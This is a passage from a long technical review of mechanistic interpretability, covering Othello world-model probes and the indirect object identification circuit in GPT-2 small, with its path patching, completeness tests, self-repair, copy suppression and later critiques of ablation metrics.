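Yuan and Søgaard compared what the models had learned by looking for a linear map to align one model's activations with another's. After alignment, GPT-2 and Bart had a similarity of 93% on random games. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. But the similarity cannot show that the models shared an accurate representation of the board. The method compares models with each other, not with the true board, and their activations can be similar because they all track the latest move or the stage of the game. Also, after training on only 20,000 games, 24% to 38% of the aligned models' moves on random games were illegal.

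Chawla and colleagues changed the game's rules instead of the model, training transformers on equal mixtures of standard Othello and one variant at a time. In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour, so the same moves can lead to a different board from the one in standard Othello. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and the starting position and legal moves also differ.

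Edits made with a probe trained on the other game worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe, even for DelFlank. They should have failed if the network had built a separate board for each game. In a third variant, which kept the rules but scrambled the tokens for the squares, the probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. A rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The common structure therefore does not depend on which token stands for which square.

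The network still has to identify which rules apply. For NoMidFlip, the researchers found a small circuit in layers 4 and 5 that responds to squares where the two games differ. They steered this circuit on openings that were legal in both games, then measured the probability assigned to moves that were legal in only one. Steering in one direction raised standard Othello's share of that probability from 48% to 68%, and steering in the other lowered it to 1%. A similar edit to a different attention head had no effect.

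The network does not represent every board it could. Random DelFlank games almost never remain legal in standard Othello beyond move 12. On longer sequences that are legal in both games, the probe for the standard board was about 99% accurate, while the probe for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate. This agrees with Brodjian and colleagues' view that a network keeps information that helps it predict. Neither result shows whether the network computes the shared board with general rules or local ones.

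### From Othello to language models

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work to support the conclusion that "LLMs build world models". *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it to make predictions. It treats the ability to acquire another such model as a separate question that the Othello edits do not resolve.

Li and colleagues' narrower claim, that their network represents the board and uses it to choose moves, has held up well for networks trained on random legal games. The probes, the successful edits, the local rules and MetaOthello all concern such networks. The claim that the network reproduces the game's rules in compact form has much less support, and the evidence fits better with many local rules that use a shared representation of the board. Ng's conclusion was too broad for the evidence he cited.

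Direct tests of language models gave mixed results. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about seating three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle with enough clues to fix the seating, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated different clues with the same implications alike. That test was also strict, since one inconsistency in five questions counted as a failure. A model that was consistent 73% of the time would get the same score if its answers were independent. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

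The training data also make it harder to generalise from Othello. Random games show every kind of legal move, including bad ones. People write with a purpose, just as championship players choose their moves, so most of the sentences they could write never appear. In this respect, ordinary text is closer to championship games, where the evidence for a coherent board is weakest.

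## The indirect object identification circuit of 2022 and its own tests

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research started with a behaviour that GPT-2 small performs well and tried to find every attention head involved in it. In the Othello experiments, researchers had instead started with known facts, the state of each square, and looked for them inside a network.

The behaviour was indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary is the indirect object. The team generated sentences from 15 templates, using 100 first names and putting the two names in either order. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference between the two names was 3.56,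 which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

The model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, because such sentences can also continue with other words. The circuit is meant to explain why the model gives one name a higher probability than the other, not why it predicts a name at all.

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows three steps:

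1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

### One sentence through the circuit

An attention head forms a query at the position it writes to and a key at every position it could read from. It reads mostly from positions whose keys match the query, and the information it copies from there is the value. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0. In the example sentence, the circuit works as follows:

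1. At "went", two previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) record that the word before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend to the first "John" and write down its position.
3. Also at the second "John", four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) look for a word that followed an earlier "John". They find "went", thanks to the previous-token heads, and this gives the position of the first "John" by another route.
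4. At "to", the last word, four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) read this information from the second "John" and add it to the queries of later heads. The S stands for subject.
5. Also at "to", three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) look back at the names. The S-inhibition signal steers them away from "John", so on average 59% of their attention goes to "Mary", and they copy that name to the output.

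The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the word "John" or away from the place where it first appeared. To separate the two signals, the team replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Swapping the first two names, for example, reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated word the same. The resulting logit differences were:

| Signal about the word | Position signal intact | Position signal reversed |
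|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", while reversing the word signal alone only halves its preference for "Mary". The second step of the algorithm therefore works mostly by avoiding a position in the sentence, and only partly by avoiding a name. The position seems to be relative, since adding text before the sentence left the logit difference unchanged.

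Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. Eight backup name movers contribute little until someone removes the regular ones. These last two classes bring the circuit to 26 heads in seven classes (2 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 8). Wang and colleagues wrote 28 in the abstracts on the NeurIPS and ICLR websites, but 26 in the paper's text and table of heads.

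The paper describes the circuit as 1.1% of the model, counting each head separately at each position in the sentence. The circuit includes 18% of the model's 144 heads.

### Path patching

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they introduced, path patching. Ordinary activation patching lets every later component react to the change, so it measures a head's total effect. Path patching measures only the effect that one head has directly on a chosen receiver, such as the final logits or another head's query. It needs a second sentence with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", in which no name is repeated. The procedure is:

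1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head fixed at its original output, except the head under study, which gets its output from the three-name sentence. Record what the receiver would now take in.
3. Run the original sentence once more, change only the receiver's input to the recorded one, and let everything after it respond normally.

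Suppose head A adds 1 to the logit difference directly and another 2 by influencing head B. Activation patching on A lowers the logit difference by 3. Path patching from A to the logits lowers it by 1, and path patching from A to B lowers it by 2.

Patching the path from each head to the logits identified the three name movers, for which patching lowered the logit difference, and the two negative name movers, for which patching raised it. Patching paths into the name movers' queries then identified the S-inhibition heads, and patching paths into the values of those heads identified two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Patching paths into the induction heads' keys identified the previous-token heads.

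Path patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so the team tested each role separately. They calculated what a name mover would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, the same test with the sign reversed gave 98%. The team also correctly predicted from the three-step algorithm that repeating both names would cause the model to make mistakes.

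### Ablation with three names

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by switching off everything outside it. They used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of sentences. The choice of sentences matters because averaging removes only the information that varies among them. A duplicate-token head detects a repeated name in every IOI sentence, so its average over IOI sentences still indicates that a name is repeated. The team first used such averages, and removing the duplicate-token and induction heads misleadingly appeared to have little effect.

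They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, and did so within each template so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. This removes information about repetition but preserves whatever the sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit does not have to supply that part of the behaviour.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

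Let M be the full model and C a circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference after mean-ablating every attention head outside C. Wang and colleagues set three criteria.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

Completeness requires the two to stay similar when they lose the same parts. For every set K of components in the circuit, this gap should be small:

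|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

Here C ∖ K is the circuit without K, and M ∖ K is the model without K.

Minimality requires every component v to matter. For each v, there should be some set K of other components for which this change is large:

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

The paper explains the need for completeness with a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by OR, so that either one is enough. Suppose the logit difference is 3 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does:

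| Proposed circuit | Parts removed | Circuit's score | Model's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C₁ | C₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C₁ and C₂ | None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ and C₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the explanation. Removing C₁ shows this, because the model still works using C₂, while the proposed circuit has no components left.

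The example also shows why minimality needs the set K. Removing one component of C₁ from the pair doesn't change the score, because C₂ takes over, so the component looks useless. If C₂ is removed first, as the set K, removing the same component lowers the score from 3 to 0.

Common search methods tend to miss one of the two branches. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribute incompleteness largely to such OR gates. A method that removes components one at a time can discard C₁ without any loss, but must then keep C₂. Methods that estimate each component's importance separately can miss both. Patching in the other direction, from the original sentence into the altered one, finds both branches but can miss components that only work together.

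GPT-2 small contains a case similar to the OR example. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, using a threshold they called arbitrary. Only four closely resemble ordinary name movers.

### How the circuit scored

The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

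Completeness is much harder to test, because 26 heads have 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million. Wang and colleagues removed ten random sets of heads, each class of heads in turn, and sets found by a greedy search to make the circuit and the model differ as much as possible. At each step, the search drew ten heads at random from those still in the circuit and added one of them to the set.

The gaps were small for random sets and for whole classes, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (This is unrelated to the earlier figure of 87%, and here a higher number is worse.) When the same few heads were removed from both, the circuit and the model could differ by almost as much as the effect that the circuit was supposed to explain.

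The greedy result should count for more than the other two, because completeness requires a small gap for every set and ten random draws test almost none of them. The greedy search was brief and partly random, so the largest gap may be bigger than 3.09. The search also did not show what was missing from the circuit. The four sets listed in the paper have four to seven heads each and mix several classes. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head.

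In the minimality test, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of K. This threshold was low, and two backup heads barely met it, lowering the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The formula also counts changes in either direction, so the negative heads pass even though removing them improves performance. One row of the minimality table implies that the whole circuit has a logit difference of 2.62, which would be 74% of the model's rather than 87%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

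Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with 13 heads. It had no backup or negative name movers, and only two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads.

| Test | Circuit with 26 heads | Circuit with 13 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gap | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Gap after removing random sets or whole classes | Small | Large |
| Gap after greedy search | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

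The simpler circuit was slightly more faithful even though it left out heads that the model uses, possibly because omissions can cancel out. Removing the two negative heads from the larger circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, more than the full model's, so a circuit without them can also lack some helpful heads and still score close to the full model. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete. The larger circuit did better in the tests with random sets and classes, but not in the greedy search.

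*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) tests completeness by removing the entire circuit from the model and checking whether the model can still do the task. This is the case where K = C. It would show that C₁ is incomplete in the OR example, but it covers only one of the 67 million subsets.

### Gaps that the paper listed

The circuit's largest gap is that it leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any one of them after the first had little effect, but removing all of them after the first lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. Removing only the first also reversed the preference. All the MLP layers were intact when the circuit scored 87%, so that figure shows only that the 26 heads are nearly sufficient when the MLP layers are working normally.

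Wang and colleagues listed several other gaps:

- They did not know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or what role LayerNorm plays.
- They did not know how the induction heads produce a position signal. Such heads normally help to predict the word that followed last time, which here would be "went".
- For lack of time, they did not check the weights of the duplicate-token and induction heads to confirm their roles. They called heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" because their attention was spread over other words too.
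- In a first look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model, some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to either name.

### How later work described the result

The paper's abstract mentions remaining gaps, and its introduction states that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests". Its main claim was that the 26 heads perform most of the task. Because the paper already reported that the circuit was incomplete, later evidence of missing parts does not contradict the original result.

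Variengien, a co-author, later applied a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces activations along every path that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Under this test, the circuit kept about 50% of the logit difference, although the measurements were very noisy. He concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had suggested, but not bad enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims.

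Other researchers often left out these reservations. Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* called the circuit "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) built on the circuit and said recent work had shown that behaviours "can be successfully reverse-engineered". A student presenting Wang and colleagues' paper at a university seminar in June 2026 wrote that it "fully reverse-engineers" the task.

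Some descriptions of the method also omit the greedy search. The survey *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the completeness test as random ablation, a test the circuit passed. Yu and colleagues criticise random sampling as unreliable without mentioning that the original paper also searched for the worst cases. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) gives the full definition of completeness but tests it only on whole classes of heads, a test the original circuit also passed.

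These omissions matter because researchers now use the circuit to test other methods. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) scored search algorithms by how well they recovered the 1,041 connections in the IOI circuit. They warned that such published circuits probably include unnecessary connections and miss more important ones. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, still uses the circuit's head classes as the standard for checking its algorithms. This kind of scoring penalizes an algorithm for finding a real component that the 2022 team missed.

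Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, used the circuit to test an AI system that works out what attention heads do. Their version omits the eight backup heads, leaving 18 heads in six groups. They found that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the system, could list the circuit's heads and their roles from memory, though it also listed head 1.4, which is not in the circuit. Heavily scrambling the experimental results made the system less accurate, so it was not relying on memory alone. But because the model could recall the circuit, the system's agreement with the published roles is weak evidence that it discovered them itself or that they are right.

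## What the indirect object circuit left out, 2023 to 2026

GPT-2 small can lose all three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, and keep about 95% of its logit difference. This surprised Wang and colleagues, who added eight backup name movers to the circuit to account for it. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step and so favours networks that still work with a part missing. Later work found other causes, as well as a second gap involving the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

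### A head that suppresses copying

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers that lower the logit of "Mary". On ordinary web text, they found that it has one main job:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
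3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In the IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", and "Mary" has already appeared, so head 10.7 lowers its logit. Without the name movers, head 10.7 has much less to suppress. If the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and head 10.7 subtracts 1, the total is 2. Removing the name movers also removes the suppression, so the logit difference falls by 2 instead of 3.

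McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the input the negative heads get from the name movers with the input they get from them on sentences with three different names. Both negative heads then paid almost equal attention to the two names in the original sentence.

The weights of head 10.7 fit the same account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. For 95.7%, the head attends to the token most strongly when the model is already predicting it. When the group deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained.

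That test kept the head's actual attention to the words the model was predicting most strongly. When the group instead calculated the attention from the strength of those predictions alone, they recovered only 25% of the effect, or 61% after several adjustments. The head's output is therefore better understood than the causes of its attention.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads hedge. One result supports this: removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues warn that hedging could be a side effect rather than the reason such heads form.

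After name movers were removed, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. The backup heads compensate differently. They raise the logit of a name they attend to, but attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied. Most of them hardly changed when the group deleted the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts "Mary", so they must respond to something else in that output, which the group did not identify.

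### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect outside IOI. They ablated one attention head at a time in several families of models, on text like the models' training data. They defined self-repair as:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

The direct effect is the amount the head itself adds to the correct token's logit. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

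Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the head's lost effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda found two mechanisms for self-repair, neither of which requires a backup component that acts only when another fails.

The first is LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and whatever remains contributes slightly more to the logits. Suppose the correct logit is 15 and the ablated head supplied 0.5 of it. If the remaining contributions grow by 2%, the new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. By a rough measure,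 LayerNorm made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

The second mechanism resembles copy suppression but occurs in MLP neurons. Some neurons partly cancel an earlier head's output, and they cancel less when that head is removed. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair in a layer, but they differed between prompts. For one head whose output feeds into the last MLP layer, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

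These results also weaken the dropout explanation. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the Pythia models, which according to McDougall and colleagues were trained without dropout. Dropout may still strengthen the effect in GPT-2, but self-repair can occur without it.

Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. These heads started copying names on IOI sentences too when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the regular name movers read. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal that a name should come next. The regular name movers come earlier, and once they have acted, the later heads may no longer receive that signal.

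Rushing and Nanda connect this to a broader hypothesis, which they call speculative, that each layer improves a running guess at the next word and leaves any remaining error for later layers to correct. In their experience, previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired, so the hypothesis cannot cover every part of the IOI circuit.

### Dormant backups or standing counterweights

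Two studies from 2026 give conflicting accounts of what the backup heads do before an ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe them as a dormant branch that becomes active when the name movers fail. To find such heads, they ablated each candidate once with the name movers present and once without them, then ranked the candidates by how much the effect grew.

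This ranking placed one of the eight known backup heads above another head 94% of the time, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking's success rate fell from 94% to about 40%, which is worse than chance.

In their experiments, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in these heads supports the behaviour.

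The backup heads are not fully dormant, since they already contribute 0.57 in the intact model by the same measure. Their contribution also grew gradually as the researchers removed more name movers. Two of the eight, heads 9.0 and 9.7, cannot be affected by the name movers, because the name movers are in layers 9 and 10 and heads in the same layer work in parallel. The outputs of these two heads must stay the same, although LayerNorm can change how much they contribute.

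*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with activation patching. The effect it measures for one component includes interactions that depend on the state of other components. In the IOI circuit, patching can therefore make some components look irrelevant and exaggerate the importance of others.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensating heads already work against the name movers' signal in the intact model, and that an ablation only releases this opposition. They call these heads counterweights and reject the idea of a reserve that switches on.

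A simple deletion cannot separate the two accounts, because it compares only two states, with and without the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal by degrees. They paired each IOI sentence with a copy in which the two names had changed places, and set the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 to:

output(λ) = average over the pair + λ × half the difference between the pair

At λ = 1 the name movers behave normally. At λ = 0 their output no longer favours either name, and at λ = −1 it is the output from the partner sentence, which favours the wrong one. For each later head, the researchers then measured E, the amount by which the logit difference falls when they replace that head's output with its output on the partner sentence. A positive E means that the head supports the correct name. Their law is a straight line:

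E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the head contributes when the name movers favour neither name, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on their signal. A head is a counterweight if γ is negative. The table uses the measured γ of two heads, with invented values for "own":

| Head | own | γ | E at λ = 1 | E at λ = 0 | E at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | −0.30 | −0.89 | −1.19 | −0.30 | +0.59 |
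| 11.2 (backup name mover) | +0.30 | −0.13 | +0.17 | +0.30 | +0.43 |

Both heads contribute more as the name movers' signal weakens, so a researcher who deleted the name movers would see both compensate. In this example, however, head 10.7 opposes the correct name in the intact model, while head 11.2 supports it. A counterweight can therefore support the right answer, as long as its contribution falls when the name movers' signal rises.

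Ten of the heads that Ahmad and colleagues examined are in layers 10 and 11, so changes to heads 9.6 and 9.9 can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with a negative γ. These were head 10.7, the remaining name mover (10.0), four of the original eight backup heads, and head 11.6, which they also classify as a backup head although it is not in the published circuit.

Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded. The last of the ten, negative head 11.10, followed a curve because much of the signal reaches it through head 10.7. When the researchers also controlled head 10.7, head 11.10 responded linearly.

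The researchers fitted a line to each head's response at λ = 1, 0 and −1, and then measured the response at λ = ½ and −½. Nearly all the new measurements were close to the lines, whereas the response of a head that switched on at a threshold would stay flat and then jump. The weights also support a graded response, because the heads whose query weights were best aligned with the name movers' output tended to have the steepest slopes. In four larger models that judged whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later components also responded to the signal in this way, but 16 of the 68 reinforced it instead of opposing it.

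The evidence from indirect object identification (IOI) is still thin. Without the measurements at λ = 1, two of the later heads no longer pass the test, and one head that the intervention cannot reach starts to pass. The extra measurements also lie between the fitted ones, so they show that the response is smooth but don't rule out a gentle curve.

The two studies also imply different sizes for the backup heads' response. The slopes of the five backup heads that follow the law add up to about 0.3, so reducing λ from 1 to 0 should raise their combined contribution by about 0.3. Gong and colleagues saw a rise of 1.11 when they deleted the name movers. The studies changed different sets of name movers and measured contributions differently, but the type of intervention may also matter. Deletion removes everything a head writes, while changing λ alters only the part that differs between the two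 names. If the name movers also write a general signal that a name has been copied, as Rushing and Nanda suspect, deletion would remove that signal but changing λ would not.

The counterweight account is therefore convincing for head 10.7, where it agrees with copy suppression and the slope is by far the steepest, but less certain for the backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some component elsewhere could be inactive in the intact model and become active only after an ablation, which would be evidence against their account as a general rule.

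### Errors that the circuits do not reproduce

All of this work asks how GPT-2 small gets the right name. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits also explain its mistakes. They generated 100,000 IOI prompts and compared only the logits of the two names. The model preferred the wrong name on 884 of them. They then checked how often each circuit made the same choice as the model, with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated:

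| Circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' manual circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The last three circuits come from automated searches, which were designed to match the model's output whether or not it is correct. Since there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that does not reproduce an error must have picked the right name. The manual circuit therefore picks the right name in about 85% of the cases where the model picks the wrong one.

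An average score hides this because errors are so rare. The three-step algorithm always picks the name that appears once, so it would match all of GPT-2 small's correct answers and none of its errors, and still agree with 99.1% of its choices overall.

The manual circuit reproduces the model's errors less often than its correct answers, and narrow margins explain little of this gap. To test whether any small disturbance would reverse the errors, Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct answers that the model had chosen by similar margins. The circuit reproduced 94.9% of those correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors.

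The automated searches might also have included too few errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in the ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Restoring 63 parts

To find what the manual circuit was missing, the group then searched through 3,574 possible additions. Each restored one attention head at one kind of position in the sentence, such as the first name or the last word. The search favoured sets of additions that reproduced errors, and penalised sets that were large or spoiled correct answers. It selected 63 additions, more than twice the number of heads in the original circuit.

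The model got 225 of 26,000 new prompts wrong. The larger circuit matched the model on 75.1% of these errors, up from 14.2% for the smaller circuit. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Overall, the larger circuit matched the model on 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers.

Two controls tested whether the choice of parts mattered. In the first, random additions with a similar structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%. Restoring almost any part of the model therefore helps somewhat, but no random set came near 75%. The second control kept the original circuit and added a constant to the logit of the repeated name, which makes the wrong answer more likely on every sentence. When the constant was set so that the circuit lost as many correct answers as it did with the 63 additions, it reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. The additions must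 therefore carry information about which sentences the model gets wrong.

Zhang and colleagues traced two omitted mechanisms in the 137 newly reproduced errors. One involves the object being given. GPT-2 small should complete "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Sara", but it prefers "Courtney". The restored heads carry information from "bone" that changes the signal the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

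To test this, the researchers patched the altered part of the S-inhibition signal into the queries of the name-copying heads in the original circuit. This alone produced the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts. They also replaced the information that the restored heads read from the object with its value for the word "snack", which corrected the answer on 107 prompts. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-inhibition heads at their earlier outputs, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, but some does not. The experiment does not show which property of "bone" causes the wrong answers.

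The other omitted mechanism changes how the model represents the correct name before any later head attends to it. Five heads in the first layer act at that name, and the MLP layers then transform their output. As a result, the name movers retrieve the correct name less strongly, while the negative name movers retrieve it more strongly and lower its logit. Patching only the name movers' keys at the correct name reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, and patching them at other positions reproduced none. Two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, were already in the published circuit, but only as duplicate-token heads at the second occurrence of the repeated name.

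Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, also found that the object affects GPT-2 small's answers. They tested 300 prompts with eight different objects, and the model failed on 93.3% of the prompts with "the keys" but only 7.5% of the others. They counted any next word except the correct name as a failure, so the model may not have named the wrong person in these cases. An SAE feature for cryptographic keys was strongly associated with the failures, but removing it did not improve the model's accuracy. The study does not confirm the mechanism that Zhang and colleagues traced.

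The 63 additions are also specific to one model and one task. The model gets fewer than 1% of these prompts wrong, so the detailed analysis is based on 137 sentences. On 5,200 new prompts, the additions lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.85 points, more than the half-point drop allowed in the search. A quarter of the errors in the main test remain unexplained.

### Whether the three-step algorithm survives

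Copy suppression is a better name for an existing part of the circuit. For head 10.7 at least, lowering the logit of "Mary" is one case of a function that isn't specific to names. "Backup name mover" is a less accurate label. It describes what eight heads contribute after an ablation, but some of them copy names even without the ablation, and two cannot respond to it.

Unlike the backup heads, which matter mostly when other parts of the model are removed, the 63 added parts show that the circuit was incomplete even for the intact model.

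The three-step algorithm still describes how GPT-2 small usually reaches the right answer. It cannot describe the whole computation, because the model sometimes fails on sentences with one repeated name, which the algorithm always gets right. Most of the traced errors still pass through the heads that carry out the algorithm. The S-inhibition heads still direct the name movers to one of the two names, but information about the object can make them favour the wrong one.

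## The same circuit under other tests, prompts and training runs

The 87% score for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit comes from one ablation method applied to one network on one family of sentences. Later studies tested the circuit in other ways or on other sentences, or looked for its counterpart in other networks.

### Six choices in an ablation test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation:

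- How finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads, neurons or sparse autoencoder features.
- Whether to replace a component's whole output (a node), only what it sends to one later component (an edge), or a full path from input to output.
- Whether the replacement is zero, noise, an average or the value from another sentence.
- Whether to ablate at every word or only at certain positions.
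- Whether to damage a normal run, or to start from an altered sentence and restore the normal activations.
- Whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections (edges) but tested it by ablating nodes, which let heads receive information through connections outside the circuit. Suppose heads A, B and C are all in a circuit, but the circuit includes only the connection from A to B. If a researcher ablates the nodes outside the circuit, C still receives A's output, whereas if the researcher ablates the edges outside it, C receives a replacement.

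Miller and colleagues varied three choices in how the IOI circuit is tested. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with values from another sentence instead of averages lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only when nodes were ablated. Ablating at every position, not just those the circuit specifies, also lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, while others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favours "John".

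The version closest to the original description, with edges and specific positions, had a median score well above 100%. A faithful circuit should match the model, so this result is no better than 87%.

Smaller details also affected the score. The original team computed its averages from about seven three-name sentences per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more. The score was higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first.

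Even the order of the arithmetic changes the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. One could instead calculate a percentage for each sentence and average the percentages. Here are two invented prompts:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
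| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

The ratio of the averages is 2 ÷ 2.25 = 89%, but the average of the ratios is 137.5%. Averaging the ratios gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the model barely prefers either name. If the model's difference were 0.01 and the circuit's were 1 on one prompt, that prompt would score 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and averaging the ratios gave the IOI circuit a much higher score overall.

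The ratio of averages is more stable, but it can hide errors that cancel out. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

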